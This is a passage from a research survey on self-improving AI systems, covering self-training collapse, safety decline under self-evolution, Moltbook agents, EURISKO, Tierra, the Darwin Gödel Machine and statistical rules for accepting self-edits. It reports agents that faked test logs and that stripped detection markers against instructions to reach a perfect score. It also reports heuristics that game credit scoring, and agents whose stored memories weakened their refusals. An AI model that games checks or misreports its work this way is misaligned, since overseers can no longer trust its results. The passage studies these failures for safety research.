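A model can also collapse when its training signal doesn't depend on its own judgment. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on programming problems. At each step, the model wrote 16 programs per problem, a grader ran them, and the REINFORCE training algorithm made the successful ones more probable. In one run, the share of problems the model solved on its first attempt rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell close to zero by step 200.

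The reward came from outside the model. Lin took human-written problems from the public collections HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, and the grader gave each program a 1 if it worked and a 0 if it didn't. But designers could store the problems and the grader in a closed system before it starts, and the run suggests that such a system can ruin itself even with a fixed checker.

Training can make the model worse because the grader checks only the programs, not the changes to the model's parameters. In Lin's interpretation, early training strengthens useful skills the model already has, while further training narrows it to brittle patterns that happened to earn rewards and damages its broader knowledge of programming. A second check could reject any new version that solved fewer problems than the old one.

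Lin tested part of this remedy by restarting from saved versions. After twenty more steps, the version from step 50 ended at 81% and the version from step 150 at zero. But starting from a good version doesn't guarantee a good result. In a comparison of three successive rounds of training on Python problems, a method that always continued from the best saved version ended at 0.4%.

The 200-step curve comes from a single run, but shorter runs show the same pattern. Lin trained models in ten successive rounds of 20 steps, with five random seeds for each model size. The 7-billion-parameter model ended at 11.8% on average, and a 3-billion-parameter model at 4.9%. Penalising the model for moving away from its previous version didn't prevent the collapse. Stopping each round near the step where the previous one had peaked raised the larger model's average to 22.2% over three seeds. A different algorithm,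 GRPO, raised it to 20.7%, but within each round the score still fell about 17 points from its peak.

### Self-play without human data

Other closed loops have improved a model without a reported collapse of this kind. Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues published in May 2025, trains a model on problems the model writes itself. The model proposes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program on the input to find the output. The model then has to work out the output from the program and input, an input from the program and output, or the program from example inputs and outputs. The interpreter checks the answer.

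The model also earns a reward for proposing useful problems. If *p* is the share of its attempts at a problem that succeed, the reward is

1 − *p*, or 0 if no attempt succeeds.

A problem that the model solves in two attempts out of eight earns a reward of 0.75, while problems that it always or never solves earn nothing. The difficulty can therefore rise as the model improves, without anyone supplying new problems.

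Training started from a single program that returned its input unchanged. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model across programming and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. Before the loop began, the model had already learned from a vast amount of human text, and the interpreter was in place. Human-written tests measured the result but didn't provide the training signal.

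These gains are compatible with the data processing inequality, because what a Python program outputs follows from rules that the system already has.

R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues published in August 2025, has no interpreter to check the answers. One copy of a model writes mathematics problems, another answers each of them many times, and the most frequent answer counts as correct. This raised the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter model by about 6.5 points. But as the problems became harder, the most frequent answer went from being right 79% of the time in the first round to 63% in the third.

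A majority vote among a model's own answers can't detect an error that most of the answers share. Suppose the model makes the same mistake in six attempts out of ten. The vote marks the mistake as correct, and training then makes it more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a wider survey of 1,250 papers, found the same division. Self-training works where a program can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and degrades elsewhere. In nearly all of those papers people still audit the outcomes, so the survey provides little evidence about loops that run unattended for years. Some newer systems are also less isolated than their names suggest. Dr. Zero, a successor from January 2026, trains without human examples but answers questions using a search engine, which brings in outside documents.

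### Safety that no test protects

Absolute Zero's interpreter checks only answers about code, so a model trained with it can get worse in other ways without losing reward. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested Absolute Zero models on several collections of harmful requests before and after self-training. Every model became less safe. When they ran the training themselves for 200 steps and tested two models every ten steps, safety declined gradually.

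This happened even though the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly unsafe. Brief safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

The experiment doesn't show that isolation caused the decline. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that further training on ordinary, harmless data from people can also weaken a model's safety. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train one copy of the model on self-generated problems and another on the same number of human-written ones. If both became equally unsafe, the cause would be training that ignores safety, not the source of the problems, though a closed system would still be affected.

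Shao and colleagues found similar declines when an agent's parameters stayed the same and only its memory changed. A coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter model worked on real software problems for three rounds and saved summaries of strategies that had helped. It refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests without these summaries and 54.4% with them. Telling the agent to treat the summaries only as references raised its refusal rate to 66.9%.

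Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In a simulated customer service job, an agent was stable for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed because it had come to associate refunds with good ratings. The ratings came from simulated customers, so the same problem could arise in a closed system that included the simulator.

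A program that rearranged an agent's working steps to improve its coding scores had a larger effect, reducing refusals from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new arrangement produced three answers and combined them, which looked harmless, but the combining step favoured more detailed answers, including more detailed harmful ones.

### A claimed impossibility

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, make a much stronger claim than these experiments support. They argue that no society of AI agents can keep evolving in complete isolation and remain as safe as it was at the start.

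They represent human safety standards by an ideal distribution π*, which gives every possible text *z* the probability it ought to have. Nearly all of that probability lies on a set of safe texts. If *P*ₜ is the distribution of texts that the agents train on in round *t*, their measure of how unsafe the system has become is

*D*(π* ‖ *P*ₜ) = Σ π*(*z*) log(π*(*z*) / *P*ₜ(*z*)),

where the sum covers all texts. It grows when *P*ₜ gives little probability to texts that are common under π*.

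In each round, the agents pool their output and may filter it. They then draw *N* samples and refit their models to those samples alone.

1. The agents' next state depends on π* only through their present state. By the data processing inequality, they can't gain information about it.
2. A kind of text with probability *p* is missing from the sample with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. If one text in 1,000 is a particular kind of refusal, a sample of 1,000 misses it 37% of the time.
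3. If a kind of text and everything similar to it are missing, refitting makes that kind rarer on average.
4. The lost probability goes to unsafe texts or to other safe ones. Either way, the measure *D* rises.

The third step is an assumption about how models learn, and it needs an allowance for small errors. The argument also assumes that some important safe texts are already rare enough to drop out of the samples. Even then, the final result is only that isolated self-evolution "typically" moves towards degradation, which doesn't prove that an isolated system can't stay safe.

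The data processing inequality doesn't close this gap, because it allows information to stay constant. It also applies to the information a system contains, not to how the system behaves. A model that refuses every harmful request and one that complies with all of them can contain the same information about which requests are harmful.

Another problem with the measure *D* is that it treats lost variety as lost safety. Suppose π* uses two wordings of a refusal, each with a probability of 50%. A model that always refuses, but uses the first wording 99% of the time, has a *D* of 2.3 bits. A model that uses both wordings equally often, but gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, has a *D* of only 0.3 bits. By this measure, the model that always refuses is less safe.

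The argument also doesn't rule out a fixed checker. Wang, Li and colleagues let the agents filter their texts by any rule that depends only on the system's state, and that rule can be the same in every round. If it identified every unsafe text, none would reach the training sample. A real filter would miss some, but how many depends on the filter and doesn't follow from isolation.

Several of the paper's remedies could run inside a closed system. One is a verifier with hard-coded safety rules and a fixed store of facts. Wang, Li and colleagues call it external, but designers could install it before the system starts. Another remedy regularly compares the agents with the original model and restores an earlier version if they have drifted too far from it. The paper's other suggestions, such as human review and fresh real-world data, would end the isolation.

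### Twenty rounds without a comparison

Wang, Li and colleagues also ran two self-evolving systems for 20 rounds, using agents based on Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters. In one, a questioner wrote questions to train a solver, and the solver's results then trained the questioner. In the other, the agents' parameters stayed fixed while they discussed topics and saved summaries in memory.

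The safety test used 50 harmful requests, with added text designed to break down the model's refusals. Another language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and the responses received a harmfulness score from 1 to 5. In the system that changed its parameters, the average score was 3.6 before any changes, so the model was already vulnerable to this attack. The score rose to 4.1 after the changes.

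Both systems became less truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on subjects such as health and law. The system with memory lost more truthfulness, perhaps because its summaries passed on factual errors, but its vulnerability to attack grew more slowly.

The experiment shows that two systems got worse, but not that isolation was the reason. It had no comparison version with outside correction, which might have declined just as much. A version with a fixed safety test would have been equally useful, because it could have shown whether a closed system can prevent the decline by itself.

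It is also unclear whether the first system was isolated. It followed the design of Dr. Zero, whose agents use a search engine, and Wang, Li and colleagues don't say whether they switched search off. If the agents could search, they received outside documents in every round. The decline would then be evidence about self-training in general, and the paper would include no closed system that changed its own parameters.

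### People behind the agents

The rest of the evidence in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Wang, Li and colleagues treat it as a closed society and sort the failures they saw into three kinds. In the first, agents agreed on falsehoods. One agent invented a lobster religion called Crustafarianism, and others announced that they had joined and wrote scriptures for it. In the second, agents stopped following safety rules. For example, some added details to a plan for destroying human civilisation. In the third, communication broke down. One agent answered a call to overthrow humanity by repeating the same compliment about software architecture, and others took up a proposal to replace English with 256 symbols.

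These examples have other possible explanations. The lobster religion could be role-play, and a simple spam program could have posted the repeated compliment. In another case, an agent published a secret access key. The replies included jokes, which the paper describes as collusion, but also warnings not to use the key and advice to replace it. The paper selects striking cases and doesn't measure how common they were or whether they became more frequent, so the cases can't show that safety declined over time.

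Moltbook wasn't closed either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. People also bypassed the site's checks for agents and posted large amounts of spam, along with hidden instructions meant to take control of other agents. In interviews for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), users described giving their agents material, direction and constraints. One brought in cybersecurity and brand protection and considered using the agent as a "brand ambassador".

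This makes it hard to tell which behaviour came from the agents and which came from people. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate the two by timing. An agent that runs by itself posts on a regular schedule, but a person can prompt it at any moment and disrupt that schedule. Without a test like this, researchers can't rule out that an apparent community of agents with a shared interest is a group of accounts that one person controls.

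The network may also have had less influence on its members than the paper's account implies. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports that an agent's behaviour depends mainly on its personality file and little on other agents. Some agents are allowed to edit that file, and in documented cases such an agent's personality drifted or became hostile. These cases are closer to self-modification than the lobster religion is, but the agents still received outside messages.

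### Conversations that converge

Two copies of a model talking to each other form a more isolated system than Moltbook. After an opening prompt, each receives only the other's messages. Each message becomes part of the text that determines the next, though this isn't self-modification because the models' parameters don't change.

Anthropic reported an unexpected pattern in such conversations in its May 2025 system card, or safety document, for Claude Opus 4. It ran 200 conversations of 30 turns each between copies of the model, with little or no instruction about what to discuss. Nearly all of them turned to consciousness, and many continued into expressions of gratitude, spiritual language and finally symbols or silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss attractor". An attractor is a state that a process approaches from many starting points. In tests that gave one copy a specific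 task, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of conversations still reached this state within 50 turns.

Later work found similar endings in models from other companies. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to assign conversations to six phases, the last two of which were spiritual convergence and compression into symbols. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached those two phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was classifying its own conversations, and the phases were already defined as a progression towards this ending.

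Models change in different directions over a conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) scored the emotions that models expressed early and late in conversations. The score for neutral language rose from 0.66 to 0.79 for Grok 4.1 and from 0.71 to 0.86 for Nemotron. It fell from 0.41 to 0.23 for Gemini Flash Lite and from 0.57 to 0.46 for Claude Haiku. Conversations between copies of a model may therefore bring out a tendency particular to that model.

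Models can converge without a second speaker. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) prompted single models to keep attending to their own processing. The models produced first-person reports of experience that were more alike across model families than their descriptions in control conditions. Newer and larger models showed the effect more strongly.

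A weak preference is enough to cause this kind of convergence if nothing opposes it. Suppose each reply keeps 90% of the previous message's subject and moves 10% of the way towards the model's favourite theme. After 30 replies, only about 4% of the original subject remains, whatever it was. A person who kept returning to the original subject could prevent this, as could a fixed program that repeated the opening question every few turns.

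This kind of drift is easy to undo while it affects only the conversation. Clearing the text restores the original behaviour because the parameters have not changed. If the system trained its successor on the transcripts, the recurring theme would be more likely to appear from the first message, and clearing the text would no longer remove it.

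## Programs that rewrite their own code

Experiments with programs that edit their own source code go back more than forty years. People can inspect each change afterwards and see what went wrong, whereas nobody can read the millions of parameters that changed in the models that trained on their own output.

### A rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries

Around 1980 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program made of heuristics, or rules of thumb. Its predecessor, AM, had made discoveries in elementary mathematics and then stopped finding new ones. In his 1983 paper *EURISKO*, Lenat attributed this to AM's inability to discover new heuristics. EURISKO could discover them because it stored heuristics, like its other knowledge, as records with named slots. A heuristic that altered the slots of a weapon design could also alter the slots of another heuristic, or its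 own.

Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* describes two of these slots in its account of how the program designed fleets for the war game Traveller. The Worth slot held a number up to 1000. A weapon called Energy Gun started at 500, and EURISKO lowered its Worth to 100 as the weapon did badly. The My Creator slot named whoever had made the concept. At first every such slot contained "Lenat", but over time more and more of them contained the names of heuristics.

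Heuristics gained Worth when they produced valuable concepts. Lenat noticed that one new heuristic had reached a Worth of 999, and at first he couldn't see why. Whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. Every instruction ran as written, but the scoring rule rewarded a heuristic that contributed nothing.

Lenat found this hard to prevent, because the heuristics could edit the whole program, including any safeguard he added. He finally moved a small core of the code to where they could not edit it. EURISKO also created a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics, on the grounds that they were bad. That heuristic happened to be one of the first EURISKO deleted, which ended the deletions. If it had been deleted later, the program could have lost most of what it had learned.

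EURISKO wasn't a closed system, because Lenat went through its results each morning and threw out ideas that looked useless. After this filtering, its fleet won a national Traveller tournament in 1981, and Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win. Most of what we know about the program comes from him.

### Populations of programs with no task

Some later experiments had no task, score or supervisor. In Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray first ran in 1990, programs shared a block of memory and competed for processor time. Ray wrote one 80-instruction program that copied itself. The interpreter occasionally flipped a bit or made a copying error, and when memory filled up, it removed old programs and ones that had caused errors.

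Soon the population contained programs of 45 instructions that had lost their copying routine and used their neighbours' instead. These parasites couldn't reproduce alone, so their numbers rose and fell with those of their hosts. Some hosts became resistant, and others captured the parasites' processor time to copy themselves. The shortest program that could copy itself had 22 instructions. Ray's original program worked correctly, but shorter programs displaced it because they copied faster.

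Unlike Tierra, which starts with a program that can already reproduce, *Computational Life* (Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2024) starts with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values stand for instructions, so a typical program contains two or three instructions and does almost nothing. In each round, the experiment joins programs in random pairs, runs each pair as one program and then separates the halves. Some instructions copy a byte to another location, so either half can overwrite itself or its partner.

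In about 40% of runs, programs that copied themselves appeared within 16,000 rounds and took over the population. This happened with and without random mutations, so self-copying programs can arise just from programs rewriting themselves and one another. The result depends on the language, though. No self-copying programs appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, although people can write such programs in it.

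These populations of programs are the most fully closed self-modifying systems anyone has studied, if a pseudo-random generator supplies the chance events. They behave much like Turing's atomic pile. For thousands of rounds most changes have no lasting effect, and then one self-copying program sets off a change that spreads through the whole population.

Purely internal change can therefore produce lasting order, because programs that copy themselves accurately outlive those that don't. But as these programs take over, they wipe out most of the earlier variety. Nothing selects for usefulness, so a designer who started such a population with a correct delivery planner should expect to lose it, as Ray lost his ancestor, unless the planner was also the best at copying itself.

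### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Modern self-editing programs use a language model to write the changes and a test to select among them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe the best-known design. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a small Python program that gives the model its tools and working instructions. The model's parameters never change. The agent can edit only the Python program, and each iteration goes as follows:

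1. An outer program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few working offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. A language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed, and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent makes the change in its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent tries 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a set of 200.
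5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The outer program discards all the others.

At step 5, the Darwin Gödel Machine requires only a working agent, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would have required a proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses the scores to choose which agents reproduce.

After 80 iterations over about two weeks, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. The best agent could view part of a file instead of the whole, replace a single piece of text, and make several attempts at a problem before choosing one. These changes also worked with a newer model, with which the starting agent solved 19% of the problems and the evolved one 59.5%.

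That result is from 2025, and later systems have scored higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists one that reached 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench problems. It used a different language model, so the difference in scores doesn't measure progress in self-modification alone.

Two ancestors of the best agent, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but their descendants later overtook all the other agents. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version without the archive, in which each new agent that could still edit code replaced the last one. A bad edit then made later edits harder, and the agent hardly improved.

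### Faked test results

The machine also found ways to score well without doing the work. Sakana AI, which built it with university researchers, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that an agent sometimes wrote a false log saying it had run its tests and passed them, when it had run none. The log then became part of the text the agent worked from, so it later treated its changes as tested. This was a small closed loop inside an open system, because the agent used its own output as evidence.

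The researchers tried to use self-modification to solve the problem of made-up tool use. They put special markers in the text so that a program could detect it, and rewarded agents when the program found few cases. Some agents found real fixes. Others removed the markers despite explicit instructions not to, and one of these got a perfect score. People discovered this by reading the archive's record of changes.

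A closed system has no such readers, and making the detector impossible to edit wouldn't have helped. The detector was intact and gave the correct output for the text it received, but the agent's own code produced that text. A fixed checker also needs evidence that the system can't alter, which it could get, for example, by running the tests itself and reading the results directly. Lenat's credit-taking heuristic exploited the same kind of gap by changing the record that the scoring rule used and leaving the rule alone.

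### What the edits contributed

Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, used the machine's public logs to test whether a rising score meant that the agents had become better at improving themselves, and found a less impressive explanation for the rise.

If an agent learned from a failure, its edit should repair the task that prompted it more often than it repairs other failed tasks. Of the 145 edits in the logs that allow this comparison, 12 repaired the task that prompted them, while about 16 would be expected by chance. On SWE-bench, a typical edit repaired about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six others.

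Selection can produce a rising score even when edits are as likely to do harm as good. Simulations of each experiment used such edits and kept the original rules for choosing parents, and they ended close to the real runs.

| Run on SWE-bench | Average change per edit | Best score in the real run | Typical best score in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents edit themselves | +1.1 points | 50% | 51% |
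| Starting agent does all the editing | −0.7 points | 39% | 44% |
| No archive | +0.1 points | 23% | 24% |

He took the spread of the simulated edits from the same logs, so the match shows that selection could be enough but doesn't rule out other explanations.

When agents edited themselves, 49% of attempts produced a working agent, compared with 33% when the starting agent did all the editing. Between the first and second halves of the run, the success rate rose from 43% to 55% with self-editing and fell from 42% to 23% with the starting agent. An editor that changes along with the code seems to edit it more reliably. But the average gain from an edit fell by 2.1 points every ten generations.

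The agents were also fragile. About half of all self-edits on SWE-bench failed to produce a working agent. If an agent had to keep every edit, and each had a 49% chance of working, it would still work after ten edits about once in 1,250 attempts. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept going because an outer program, which the agents couldn't edit, discarded the failures.

Rong He then ran a controlled experiment that is directly relevant to systems that start without errors. A model with 4 billion parameters answered 180 reasoning questions while following three lines of instructions, and then revised those instructions. When it revised them after seeing a question it had got wrong and the correct answer, its score fell by 19 points on average. Only 4 of 27 revisions raised the score. Three revisions that the model made without feedback, the closest case to a closed system, lowered the score by an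 average of 35 points.

Much of the damage came from changes to one line, an instruction to keep the reasoning short and end with the answer in a set format. Many revisions reworded or dropped this line, and the model then ran out of space or gave its answer in a form the scoring program didn't accept. More lenient scoring recovered about half of the loss. In a second study, the experimenters kept the format line outside the text the model could edit, and revisions of correct instructions then lowered scores by at most one point on average. The two studies differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that protecting a single line can prevent much of the harm.

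The model also had trouble recognising a bad rule in its own instructions. In one test, the experimenters added a rule to write counts in words. The model followed the rule and answered "five" where the correct answer was "5", so the scoring program marked it wrong. In six of twelve cases, the model concluded that it had failed to follow the rule. None of the twelve revisions solved the problem, and two stated the rule more firmly.

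### Good scores and good descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that programs well will also be good at improving its own program. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that agents often have one ability without the other. They call the ability to produce good descendants metaproductivity and estimate it from the scores of an agent and all its descendants.

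The Huxley-Gödel Machine selects parent agents by their descendants' scores, which helped it do better than earlier methods on SWE-bench with less processor time. Suppose agent A solves 50% of the tasks and its descendants solve 40%, 42% and 41%, while agent B solves 45% and its descendants solve 50%, 55% and 58%. B is the better parent, but selecting by the agents' own scores would favor A.

An approval rule that checks only the next version of an agent can accept an edit that raises the agent's immediate score but ruins its ability to improve later. The new agent passes every test of its own ability, and the harm appears only in its successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine addresses this by testing an agent's descendants, which takes time. If those descendants turn out badly, a system can go back only if it has kept its earlier versions.

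Another design lets the agent edit the procedure that proposes edits. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combined the part that solves tasks and the part that makes changes into one program that can rewrite both. The agents gave themselves a lasting memory and a record of past performance, and these additions also helped in subjects the agents had not practised. But in the main experiments, the language model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed. The paper doesn't claim that improvement sped up or could continue without limit.

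### Corrections that made oscillations worse

A self-modifying system's performance can also swing back and forth, unlike the sudden breakdowns and slow declines described so far. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes Pythia, a system that repeatedly rewrote its own instructions for detecting symptoms in clinical text. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with a symptom whom it detected, swung between 100% and zero from one version to the next.

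The swings were worst for the rarest symptom, brain fog after COVID-19, which 3% of the patients had. If the system tested itself on 100 patients, only three would have brain fog, so a different result for one of them would change sensitivity by 33 percentage points. Overall accuracy didn't reveal the problem, because a program that declared every patient free of brain fog would have been 97% accurate. One version detected no cases of brain fog and was still 95% accurate.

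The researchers first added a guiding agent to monitor and correct the process. When Pythia became too cautious, the agent pushed it to report more cases. Pythia then reported too many, the next correction went too far the other way, and the swings grew. The self-correcting program with a gain of 2.1 fails in the same way.

A simpler method worked, which was to have a selector agent compare all the versions after the rewriting had finished and choose the best. The chosen version outperformed an expert-written list of terms by 331% for brain fog and by 7% for chest pain.

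The rewriting remained unstable, but the selector made the instability harmless. That is possible only if the versions do no damage while they run and every old version is still available. The selector also needs cases with known answers. Designers could store those in a closed system, but with only a few positive cases, the version that looks best may have scored well by chance. The Massachusetts General Hospital researchers list better selection criteria among the problems they still have to solve.

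### Undoing only the visible change

Returning to an earlier version works only if the system restores everything that changed. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides an agent into layers that are progressively harder to inspect. A written self-description is easy to read and restore. Stored memories are readable, but their effect on behaviour isn't obvious. Changes to a model's parameters are the hardest to interpret.

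Tallam tested what happens when someone restores only the self-description. An agent started with a description that called for careful answers that stated doubts openly. Tallam replaced it with one that called for short, decisive answers, let the agent build up memories under the new description, and then put the old one back. Another language model scored how decisive the agent was on five difficult tasks, such as deciding whether to approve a contract.

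| Condition | Decisiveness score |
|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 |
| New description, no memories | 7.0 |
| New description, with memories | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 |

The change had raised the score by 5 points, and 3.4 of those points (68%) remained after the restoration. An inspector who read only the description would have concluded that the agent was back to normal.

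The experiment is small and does not include an agent that kept its careful description throughout. Simulated users kept asking for speed and confidence while the agent built up its memories, so an agent with the original description might have stored the same requests and become just as decisive. The memories clearly carried the behaviour, just as stored summaries weakened a coding agent's refusals in the tests by Shao and colleagues, but the edited description may not have caused it.

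The agent's model never changed, so restoring the memory along with the description would have brought back the original agent exactly. A backup of a closed system must therefore include every part that a rewrite can affect, even indirectly. Tallam adds that delay makes recovery harder, because each layer has more time to change the others.

### Requiring statistical evidence

Most self-editing programs keep a change if it raises a test score. The score depends partly on luck, so a system that tries hundreds of changes will keep many that don't help. Wang and colleagues point out in their work on the limits of self-improving agents that the procedure that selects changes can overfit just as a learner can.

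*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how often this happens. Small language models repeatedly edited their own instructions for answering school mathematics and science questions, and kept any edit that raised the score on a small, reused set of problems. When no real improvement was available, they adopted 13 to 21 useless or harmful edits per run, and the weakest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points.

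PACE replaces this rule with a betting test. The old and new versions answer the same questions, and the test ignores any question that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with an imaginary $1 and bets half of its current money on the new version for each remaining question. The money grows by half if the new version is right and shrinks by half if the old version is right. The system adopts the edit only if the money reaches $20.

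Reaching $20 takes eight wins with no losses, or ten wins with one loss. If the new version is no better than the old one, the bet is fair at best, so the expected amount never rises above $1. The chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, no matter how long the test runs or when the system decides to stop. In the experiments, PACE adopted almost no changes when no improvement was available, and it adopted only the large improvement when the experimenters had planted one.

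The guarantee covers each edit separately, so a system that tests 1,000 useless edits may still adopt about 50 of them. A system that runs indefinitely would keep adding errors, as in the earlier calculation with a constant chance of failure.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* addresses this by limiting the total chance of error over the whole run and dividing it among successive edits. For example, the first edit could have a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing, the second 1.25%, and so on, keeping the total below 5%. Later edits then need stronger evidence. With the bet above, the first edit would need ten straight wins and the tenth would need 25. The paper uses a different schedule, but the shares must shrink under any fixed total, so a long-running system accepts fewer and fewer changes.

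An edit can also change the conditions under which the system judges it, for example by changing which tasks the agent takes on. The design therefore subtracts a penalty that grows with the difference between the old and new versions' results, and rejects the edit if the remainder is too low. It is unknown whether this is enough, because the underlying theorems assume that the data and the evaluator are independent of the learner. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* describes it as an open conjecture that the theorems hold in a loop created by the agent itself. If an assumption fails, the guarantee no longer applies, but the system may still behave well.

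Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, give a rule for comparing an edit's repairs with the new failures it may cause. Suppose an agent fails on 40% of its tasks, and an edit may change its results on the other 60% by up to 5 points on average. In the worst case, this lowers the overall score by 0.6 × 5 = 3 points. To guarantee a net improvement, repairs to the failing tasks must raise the overall score by more than 3 points. If they raise it by 8, the net improvement is at least 5.

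The system only has estimates of these numbers, so the rule also subtracts a margin for measurement error. Cai and colleagues prove that the guaranteed gains then add up over the whole run, except with a small probability that the designers choose in advance. The proof allows the edits to depend on one another, but it assumes that the reward and the mix of tasks stay the same and that the system renews its reference data after each change. A closed system could measure the new version again, but only on tasks its designers had stored.

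The rule also stops approving edits when the agent's average reward is high. If an agent fails on 10% of its tasks and the margin for error is 4 points, the rule must allow for a loss of 4.5 points plus the margin, so it can't approve anything once the average reward reaches 91.5%. The agent then stays as it is, which is stable but may leave real improvements unused. Cai and colleagues describe another rule that can approve edits above this limit by measuring each edit's actual losses.

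In one constructed case, a first edit brings a real gain but leaves the agent unable to produce another acceptable edit. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reports a milder version of this problem in practice. Testing the current agent's score cannot prevent it.

Other recent designs apply similar tests. *SAGE* (2026) compares which items an edit repairs and which it breaks, because a total score can hide seven repairs and six new failures. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent worked on itself for four nights. It kept an edit on one night, when all five of its tests clearly favoured it, and withdrew its changes on the other three, when none did.

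### How closed these systems are

None of the self-editing programs with a task was closed in the full sense.

| System | What it could rewrite | What stayed fixed or came from outside |
|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Its heuristics and concepts | Protected core, Lenat's daily pruning |
| Tierra and the random-byte programs | The programs themselves | Interpreter |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools and working methods | Language model, tests, archive, choice of parents |
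| Hyperagents | The same, plus the way it proposes edits | Language model, tests and, in the main experiments, choice of parents |
| Pythia | Its instructions | Patient cases with known answers |

How close the Darwin Gödel Machine came to being an isolated self-modifying AI depends on what counts as part of the system. If the system is only the agent, it receives outside input in every iteration, because a separate program runs a benchmark that people wrote. The model that proposed changes also received the results of tests that were hidden from the agent. If the system also includes the benchmark, the archive and the language model, almost nothing enters after the start except the researchers' supervision, but most of this larger system can't change.

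The experiments therefore give no direct evidence about a closed system that can rewrite everything, including its own tests. Chen and colleagues found few fully closed loops of any kind in their survey. They consider a closed loop that rewrites its own standard of success to be the most consequential case.

The experiments show that improvement depended heavily on the fixed parts of the system, which the agents couldn't edit. Without the archive, improvement nearly stopped. When a model could edit its own answer format, a working set of instructions got worse. The agents generated changes, about half of which failed outright in the SWE-bench run, and the fixed parts kept the good ones.

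### Research automation in AI laboratories

The largest self-improvement loops are the AI laboratories, where models help build their successors. In *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. Chen and colleagues note that Anthropic still describes choosing research problems as a bottleneck that needs people.

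In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each piece of work, so the figure depends partly on the judgement of the systems it describes.

OpenAI made a comparable claim that month. *Research Acceleration* (September 2026) announced a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. *OpenAI Just Hit a Milestone on the Road to Self-Improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours had still needed human help. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

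Kirgis and colleagues found a similar limit in an outside test, described in *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (July 2026). They gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

A laboratory without human researchers would still receive information from outside. Its models would learn from new data, run experiments whose results weren't already known, and receive complaints from users when something broke. Automation removes human researchers as a source of correction. Isolation would remove these other sources too, and no laboratory has reported trying this.
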